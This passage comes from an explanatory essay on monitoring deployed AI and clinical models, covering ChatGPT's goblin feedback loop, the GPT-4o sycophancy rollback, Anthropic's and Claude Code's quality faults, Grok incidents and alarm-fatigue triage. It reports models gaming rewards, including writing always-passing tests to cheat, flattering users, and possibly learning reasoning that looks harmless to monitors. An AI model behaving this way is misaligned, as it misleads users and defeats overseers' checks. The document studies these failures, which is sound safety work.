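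They judge the overconfidence monitor with doctors deciding freely a reasonable choice for this hospital, and it needs the fewest resources of the corrected designs. But the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions, so the records included everything that influenced those decisions. The results don't show how the monitor would perform if doctors also acted on things they saw at the bedside but didn't record.

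Ansari and colleagues object that these methods can raise an alarm but don't estimate how accurate the model now is. They also argue that the accuracy monitor fails when doctors already used the treatment before the model arrived. Their alternative estimates how many cases the model has prevented and adds them back:

effect of the model = (treatment effect × share treated now) − (treatment effect × share treated before)

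If the drug lowers the risk by 15 points, and nobody got it before but everyone gets it now, the model's effect is −15 points. Subtracting that from the observed 15% gives 30%, which matches the prediction. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believes the drug lowers the risk by 10 points instead of 15, it will estimate the untreated risk at 25% and conclude that a sound model overpredicts. If the untreated risk has doubled to 60%, a drug that halves it now removes 30 points. A hospital still using the old figure of 15 would estimate the untreated risk at 45%, which reveals the fault but understates its size. The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

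### The goblins in ChatGPT

A feedback loop can also form when a company reuses a model's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how such a loop filled ChatGPT's answers with mentions of goblins.

ChatGPT let users choose its personality. One option, Nerdy, had instructions to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained the model for this personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and receives a score, or reward, for each. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, unintentionally gave especially high scores to answers with metaphors about creatures.

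In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the chatbot's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI has published only the percentage increases, so outsiders can't tell how rare the words still were.

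GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI's staff compared responses by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If every personality had started at the same rate, a tenfold rise in Nerdy alone would have raised ChatGPT's overall count by only 22.5%.

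The staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Anyone who had used that reward to monitor the personality would have seen mentions of goblins as an improvement.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy but not the third of mentions that came from elsewhere. When OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training, it found that they had increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. It describes the loop in five steps:

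1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to use the word.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

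Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a rule to the agent's instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the rule, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons". TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* reports that ChatGPT itself still produced a "filesystem goblin" and several similar phrases in one conversation about a presentation.

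OpenAI has strong evidence that the reward caused the increase in creature words, because the reward favoured those words and they clustered where it applied. The evidence that reusing the model's answers in training made the increase worse is weaker. The fine-tuning data contained creature words, so this feedback loop was possible, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

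Later experiments suggest that a habit can spread even if nobody reuses the model's answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on answers containing "goblin", always under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". The model then mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that instruction and in 39% under other instructions not used in the fine-tuning. Filtering reused answers would not have prevented this spread.

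Zhao and colleagues found that habits usually spread further when the training instruction resembled the model's default character. When they taught a model the goblin habit with no instruction before teaching it again under a particular personality, the gap between that personality and others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This may help explain why goblins were hard to contain once they had entered ChatGPT's general training data. However, these experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas the Nerdy training used rewards.

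### Breaking the loops

The least controversial precaution is to record what people did in response to each output. A hospital needs to know who saw a prediction, when, and which treatment followed. A company that trains language models can label every reused answer with the model and instructions that produced it, so staff can find and remove a bad batch.

Such records are easy to misuse. In the example where doctors treat the 800 sickest patients, 140 of them (17.5%) fall ill despite the drug, compared with 20 of the 200 untreated patients (10%). A model that includes treatment as an input would learn to associate the drug with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to an ordinary prediction model can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes for this reason. The records are useful only if they also show why the doctors chose those 800 patients, and they rarely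 include all the reasons.

A randomly chosen comparison group avoids this problem. The hospital withholds the model's predictions from a small share of patients, treats them as it would without the model, and uses their outcomes to check and retrain it. But withholding predictions may harm some of them. Suppose doctors would give none of these patients the drug without a prediction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the untreated risk from 30% to 40%, the hospital needs about 350 such patients before the rise and 350 after it. In the first group alone, the drug would have kept about 50 people from falling ill.

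*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) concludes that whether it is acceptable to withhold predictions from some patients depends on the setting, and that every alternative has drawbacks. A model goes out of date if nobody updates it, and can learn to underestimate risk if it is updated without a comparison group. The case for withholding predictions gets weaker once doctors rely on them as part of normal care. Researchers could instead randomise whole wards or hospitals, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, but such trials can take years, and the model may be outdated when they end. The choice is much easier where mistakes do little harm, as when a music service withholds recommendations from 2% of its listeners.

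Operators of systems that learn from rewards can also keep some monitoring signals out of training. A model rewarded for a high score on some measure may learn to raise that score without improving the behaviour the score is meant to reflect. For example, OpenAI made user ratings part of GPT-4o's reward, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback. The ratings then became less useful as an independent check on the model.

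A model's written reasoning is another such signal, because people and programs read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let the models that assigned rewards read this reasoning during some of its training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI presented evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

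Keeping monitoring signals out of training has a drawback, because the measure that best reveals a fault is often also the best one for training it away. A company that finds deception in a model's reasoning, for example, has to leave that evidence out of the reward and correct the model another way. Separation is also hard to maintain. If staff train ten versions and release the one with the best monitoring score, they have selected for that score even though no reward used it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a second set of measurements that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions, but it then has to pay for both sets.

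Some corrections don't need the monitoring signal. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changes in the answers a model gives without special instructions. In the goblin experiment, this cut mentions under other instructions from 39% to 4.5% while leaving the habit in place where they had trained it. They also tried the penalty on programming tasks in which a model could earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. With ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the instruction. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its gain in real programming ability, and the method didn't require a cheating detector. Zhao and colleagues tested this on one small model and one known way to cheat, so a company using it on a larger model would still need a separate measurement to check whether it had worked.

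## Deciding whether an anomaly is noise

When an alarm goes off or complaints rise, someone has to decide whether the system has changed. Often it hasn't, and dismissing the signal is correct. But people who dismiss signals every day can start doing so without investigating, and then they will dismiss real faults too.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company runs a monitor over a million chatbot conversations, and 1 in 10,000 of them contains a serious failure. The monitor catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

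| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a failure | 100 | 99 |
| Without a failure | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

About 1 flag in 100 marks a real failure, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 99% of the time. If each flag took two minutes to read, reading them all would take about 337 hours, or 3.4 hours for each failure found.

Failures this rare occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI accepts some false alarms when it searches for unsafe conversations, because a stricter detector would miss too many real ones.

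Even when harm is a hundred times more common, most flags can be wrong. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for harmful content. If 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of the service's flags would be correct in three categories, including bullying. In three other categories, the service flagged none of the harmless examples. With fewer than 120 such examples in each category, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%, and at that rate only one flag in five would be correct. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 370 harmless examples with no false alarms.

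A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If another equally good monitor rechecks the 10,098 flags, it keeps 98 of the real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so roughly half of the remaining flags are real. The gain will be smaller if both monitors wrongly flag the same jokes.

The company can also watch the total number of flags. Suppose the million conversations are one day's traffic, and the number of failures doubles from 100 to 200. The monitor then raises about 98 more flags a day. The daily total normally has a standard deviation of about 100, so this is a shift of about one standard deviation, which a CUSUM would take about ten days to detect.

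### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have studied the effects of constant false alarms on staff for longer than AI companies have. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

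Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many alarms, had contributed to the death.

Two common explanations for alarm fatigue are that people are overloaded with uninformative alerts and that they gradually get used to any alert they see often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points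 in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

These results support the overload explanation. However, they are correlations, and the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so people seem to get used to some alerts. The lesson for the shop is to merge repeated alerts about the same fault before trying to make alerts more noticeable.

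People are also more likely to overlook something when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people search images for a target, the share of targets they miss can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% when the target becomes rare. If this also applies to reading conversations, which nobody has shown, the reviewers of those 10,098 flags would miss 30 to 40 of the 99 real failures.

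Planting known cases can help people spot rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of images. They found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T and revealed the answer after each one. Many countries require airport baggage screeners to use a similar system, which projects pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

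A company could plant known failures among its flagged cases in the same way, which would also show how many its reviewers miss. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was mostly limited to targets resembling the planted ones, so planting rude answers would probably not help reviewers notice flattering ones.

### Normalisation of deviance

Sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can dismiss a real warning for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she began her research on the space shuttle Challenger expecting to find that managers had broken the rules. Instead, she found from the records that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions.

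Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three kinds of signal that made it seem reasonable to keep flying with eroded O-rings:

- Mixed signals. After a flight with damage came one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem.
- Weak signals. Some incidents fell outside the accepted range, but in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur.
- Routine signals. Damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

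Each safe return of the shuttle strengthened the belief that O-ring erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, which made this normalisation easier because damaged O-rings didn't stand out.

Mixed signals are a particular risk for anyone running an AI system. Suppose the shop's assistant has a fault that causes a bad week three times in ten. After one bad week, the staff reword its instructions. Even if the new wording does nothing, the next week has a 70% chance of looking normal, in which case the staff will think they have solved the problem.

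NASA's layers of review did not protect it, because each level relied on the project engineers' evidence and conclusions and so mostly confirmed their first judgement. The commission that investigated the accident also found that NASA's tracking system had let flights continue despite the erosion, with no record of waivers.

After Challenger, NASA began to record every anomaly and analyse trends. It still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank hit the wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager discounted foam as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan attributes the repetition partly to budget and schedule pressure, which better records did not relieve.

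Her evidence comes from two disasters, which show that each dismissal can look sensible to competent people who follow the rules. NASA also flew with many anomalies that never caused harm, so we can't infer from these cases how often a long series of dismissals ends badly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a conflict between good test results and testers' unease when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

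One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no measurement of how much each change contributed.

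The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small share of users who get a new version with that of other users. Four employees recalled that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

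OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results.

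The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results on measures that didn't cover sycophancy against a vague impression of the problem, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also have more serious effects by validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery without replacing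 the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to its late-March update, which was also sycophantic, because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had already received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

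OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account promised several changes to the release process:

- Problems such as deception, made-up facts and an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
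- Tests for sycophancy become part of every release review.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

These promises leave open how strong a warning has to be. When OpenAI first checked ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" that November, the increase didn't seem especially alarming.

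The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers. The A/B result was indeed weak evidence against the testers' concern, because user ratings had become part of the reward and a model that had learned to flatter would also do well in the A/B test.

It is harder to say how much the testers' concern should have counted on its own. Their warning carries more information if they rarely feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they do.

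### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

The first warnings Anthropic received came from users, who began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers eventually found three separate faults.

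The first was the routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of the model's requests. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4, though the fix took longer to reach some cloud platforms.

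Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A low misrouting rate can affect many users because each user sends many requests. Even without stickiness, someone who sends 50 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a one-in-three chance that at least one will be.

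The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, a type of Google chip. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected three models, and engineers reversed the change on September 2.

The workaround of December 2024 had masked the third fault. The TPU software had been dropping the most probable token because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. In late August, engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the third fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

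This fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. They did the same for Opus 3 eight days later, after users reported matching problems. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

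The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed in order to find the causes. Recording which server, software version and settings produced each answer can reduce this conflict, because engineers can then compare complaint rates between servers without reading any conversations.

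Anthropic kept investigating after it had found some of the causes. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, reported on September 9 that two faults were resolved and that staff were still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the log added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. If Anthropic had assumed that the two faults explained every complaint, Opus 3 users might have waited longer.

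Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### How an average hides a fault

A test that measured average quality would have had little chance of detecting the routing error in early August. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and misrouting cuts this to 60%.

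When misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, the average success rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points, to 79.84%. The sample-size formula used earlier for the shop's probes gives the number of answers needed from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop:

*n* = 2.8² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7984 × 0.2016) / 0.0016² ≈ 983,000

When the affected share is 16%, the average falls by 3.2 points, to 76.8%, and about 2,600 answers from each version are enough. This share is 20 times as large, and the required sample is almost 400 times smaller, because the sample size depends on the square of the difference.

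The fault is far easier to find if the operator measures the affected server type separately. The comparison is then between 80% and 60%, and detecting that difference takes only about 80 answers from each version.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which group to examine. Suppose an operator tests 20 types of server separately, using a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Each type then needs about 150 answers per version, or 3,000 across all 20 types, which is still less than 1/300 of the number needed to test the overall average.

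Dividing traffic into groups works only if one of the groups matches the requests the fault affects. If only half the requests in a group are affected, its success rate falls by 10 points instead of 20, and detecting the drop takes about 550 answers per version. Dividing traffic by customer age would not have helped with a routing error. Server type, software version, model, product and request length are better for finding infrastructure faults, while language, topic and user group are better for finding changes in the model's behaviour.

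### The cost of chasing every complaint

Complaints can also rise when the system hasn't changed. If the shop's traffic doubles before Christmas, 20 complaints a day become 40 even though customers are no less satisfied. Dividing complaints by conversations corrects for that, but not for a change in how readily people complain. If a newspaper article about bad chatbots raises the share of dissatisfied customers who complain from 5% to 10%, the complaint rate doubles.

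OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints about Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use of the product nor its main metrics had shown a decline. The company still formed a group that spent a week solely proposing and testing possible causes. Staff sorted through more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 optional software settings and rechecked over 100 code changes.

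They found several partial causes for the complaints, some of them real faults, but no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting Codex to more tools, and more sessions were running long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which made the model less accurate.

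The investigation made complaint counts harder to interpret. At the start, OpenAI improved its feedback command and encouraged people to use it. This was a sensible way to find faults, but it would raise the number of reports even if quality stayed the same. A stable set of probes, or a random sample of conversations scored the same way every week, doesn't have this problem.

Even an extensive search can miss a fault that affects only some users. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer John Zachary Fitch traced one such fault to a version of Codex released on October 1, 2025. The software removed settings that other programs use to find certain libraries, so some calculations ran without the fast mathematical code or graphics chips they were meant to use, often with no error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7. He reported the cause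 in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI had published its findings, and OpenAI's release notes confirm the fault and its correction. The fault probably had little effect on average users because it required a particular set-up.

Whether to investigate a warning depends on the costs as well as the chance that it is real. If an investigation costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth doing when the chance of a real fault is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose delaying an update for three days would cost the shop $300, and a bad update would cost it $10,000. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 3%, so a tester whose warnings are right only one time in twenty would still be worth listening to.

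The same rule can justify reading flags that are almost always false. If a flag costs $1 to read and has a 1% chance of being real and preventing a $200 loss, reading it saves $2 on average, which is more than it costs. If the loss is only $20, reading the flag saves $0.20 on average, so the shop should read a random sample instead or improve the monitor first. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring a signal, though it is a good reason to make the first check cheap.

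### A triage procedure

The shop can deal with anomalies in four steps.

1. Check the slices. Before calling an anomaly noise, compare error and complaint rates by server, software version, product, language and type of request. Check recent changes too, including those that looked routine. If one slice has moved and the others haven't, retest it with new answers, since some slice will always look bad by chance.

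2. Record each dismissal with a reason that could turn out to be wrong, and an expiry date. "Probably random" isn't enough unless the entry says what should happen next if it is true. The table shows an example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Complaints about late parcels rose from 4 to 9 a day |
| Reason for dismissal | A courier strike in the north |
| What would disprove it | Complaints rise in the south too, or stay above 5 a day a week after the strike ends |
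| Expiry date | March 17 |

Someone is due to check the prediction on March 17, and if nobody does, the anomaly reopens automatically. "Noise" can also be a testable reason for closing an anomaly. Five more runs of the 200 probes should give about 50 wrong answers out of 1,000 if the assistant's error rate is still 5%, and about 80 if it has risen to 8%. Random variation will rarely make one rate look like the other.

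3. Count repeats. The shop's first alarm rule, eighteen wrong answers in a morning, gives a false alarm on about 1.2% of mornings. One alarm is easy to dismiss. But if nothing has changed, three or more alarms in 30 mornings have a probability of only about 0.5%. The count should group anomalies by the behaviour affected, whatever explanation staff gave at the time. Otherwise, three similar anomalies with three different excuses will look like three unrelated events.

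4. Let qualitative warnings block a release. If an experienced tester thinks a new version is wrong, the shop holds it and asks for example conversations. Staff turn the concern into a test and run it on both the old version and the new one. Detecting a rise in flattering answers from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 answers from each version. Good results on other measures can't lift the block, because they don't address the concern. The shop also records how often each kind of warning proves right, so that it can learn how much weight to give the next one.

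The second step has some support from medicine, where hospitals have tried requiring clinicians to justify overriding a severe alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this was feasible in single-site studies. Feasibility is weak evidence that the requirement prevents harm, and clinicians who have to justify dozens of overrides a day may start pasting in the same sentence. The shop should therefore require a written reason only for anomalies that could be serious, and let the monitor merge or discard the rest under rules that someone reviews.

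A fixed time limit helps to stop investigations from taking up too much staff time. The shop might allow two hours for a first look at any anomaly, and a full day if one slice has clearly moved or the same behaviour has come up three times. If the time runs out without an answer, staff record the anomaly as unexplained and give it an expiry date. Until that date, it still counts as an earlier occurrence if the behaviour comes up again.

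## Finding the cause and choosing a correction

Once the shop has decided that an anomaly is probably real, customers go on getting bad answers while staff look for the cause. The work goes best in this order:

1. Limit the harm, for example by passing refund questions to a person.
2. Compare the start of the anomaly with a record of everything that changed around that time.
3. Reproduce the fault deliberately.
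4. Remove the suspected changes one at a time to find which removal makes the fault disappear.
5. Correct the cause.

Limiting the harm can destroy evidence needed for the later steps. If the shop overwrites the faulty assistant with an older version, nobody can run the faulty one again. Staff should keep a copy of the faulty version where customers can't reach it, along with its settings and the logs of some bad conversations. They should also write down when the stopgap began, because complaints will fall from then on even if nobody has found the fault, and someone may later credit the fall to whatever the staff changed last.

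### A record of changes

A CUSUM gives an approximate start date, and staff can then check a record of changes for what happened shortly before it. The record has to cover instructions, software releases, server settings, connected tools, documents, experiments and the provider's updates, with the time each one reached each product. If a fault appears in the phone app on Thursday and on the website on Friday, the first changes to check are those that reached the app before the website.

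Two incidents at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, show how such a record can fail. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including one about a picture of a dog. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, and restored the earlier text. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

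xAI traced Grok's July 8 posts praising Hitler to a software update made at about 11 PM on July 7. The update, which was separate from the published prompt, had added outdated instructions to what Grok received. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff ran removal tests and blamed three of the added lines, including an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. An edit to the published prompt had been suspected first. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the antisemitic posts came afterwards.

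Both changes came shortly before the fault, so the dates alone could not identify the cause. The replacement prompt gives xAI's explanation some support. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that this prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could back them with evidence. If Grok behaved acceptably with that instruction in place, the instruction was probably not enough to cause the fault by itself. It could still have made the added lines more harmful, and xAI did not publish its test results.

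Reading the published prompt would have helped little in July, because the outdated lines came from other code. The shop should therefore log the complete text the model receives, including anything other software adds to the prompt. Where privacy rules forbid that, the shop can store only the standing instructions, or a hash of them, which is a short code that changes whenever the instructions do. An unexpected new hash at 11 PM would have pointed xAI's staff to a possible cause before the first complaint.

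### Three changes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long on high that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic chose this trade-off deliberately and explained it in a message in the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

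The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce computation. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn of that session. Claude continued editing files without access to its reasons for earlier edits, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.

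Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | Less reasoning by default |
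| March 26 to April 6 | Less reasoning by default; deleted reasoning in resumed sessions |
| April 7 to April 9 | Deleted reasoning in resumed sessions |
| April 10 to April 15 | None of the three |
| April 16 to April 19 | Length limit |

The problems therefore affected users at different times. Someone who had manually set the reasoning to high would have had no trouble until March 26. Someone who never resumed an old session would have seen Claude Code recover on April 7, while someone with long sessions would have had trouble for three more days. Together, their reports looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anyone judging the April 7 reversal by total complaints might well have concluded that it had failed.

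Anthropic could confirm at once that its API, which serves the same models, was unaffected. That made the model an unlikely cause and pointed to Claude Code's own software.

Engineers took much longer, more than a week, to find and confirm the cause of the bug in that software. The change of March 26 had passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. It did harm only in resumed sessions, which few of those tests would have included. Two unrelated changes then hid the bug from the engineers. One was an experiment with message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used.

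Some customers normally work in resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven such sessions open on his machine, after closing dozens a few days earlier, and estimated that he used old sessions more than new ones. A fault that is rare across all sessions can therefore still affect most of one person's work.

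A failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weak evidence against the fault unless the attempt copies the complainant's conditions. If 2% of test sessions meet the conditions for a bug, twenty ordinary tests have a 67% chance of missing it, and it takes 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single test may be enough if the tester first leaves the session idle for an hour, as the customer did, and turns off every internal experiment.

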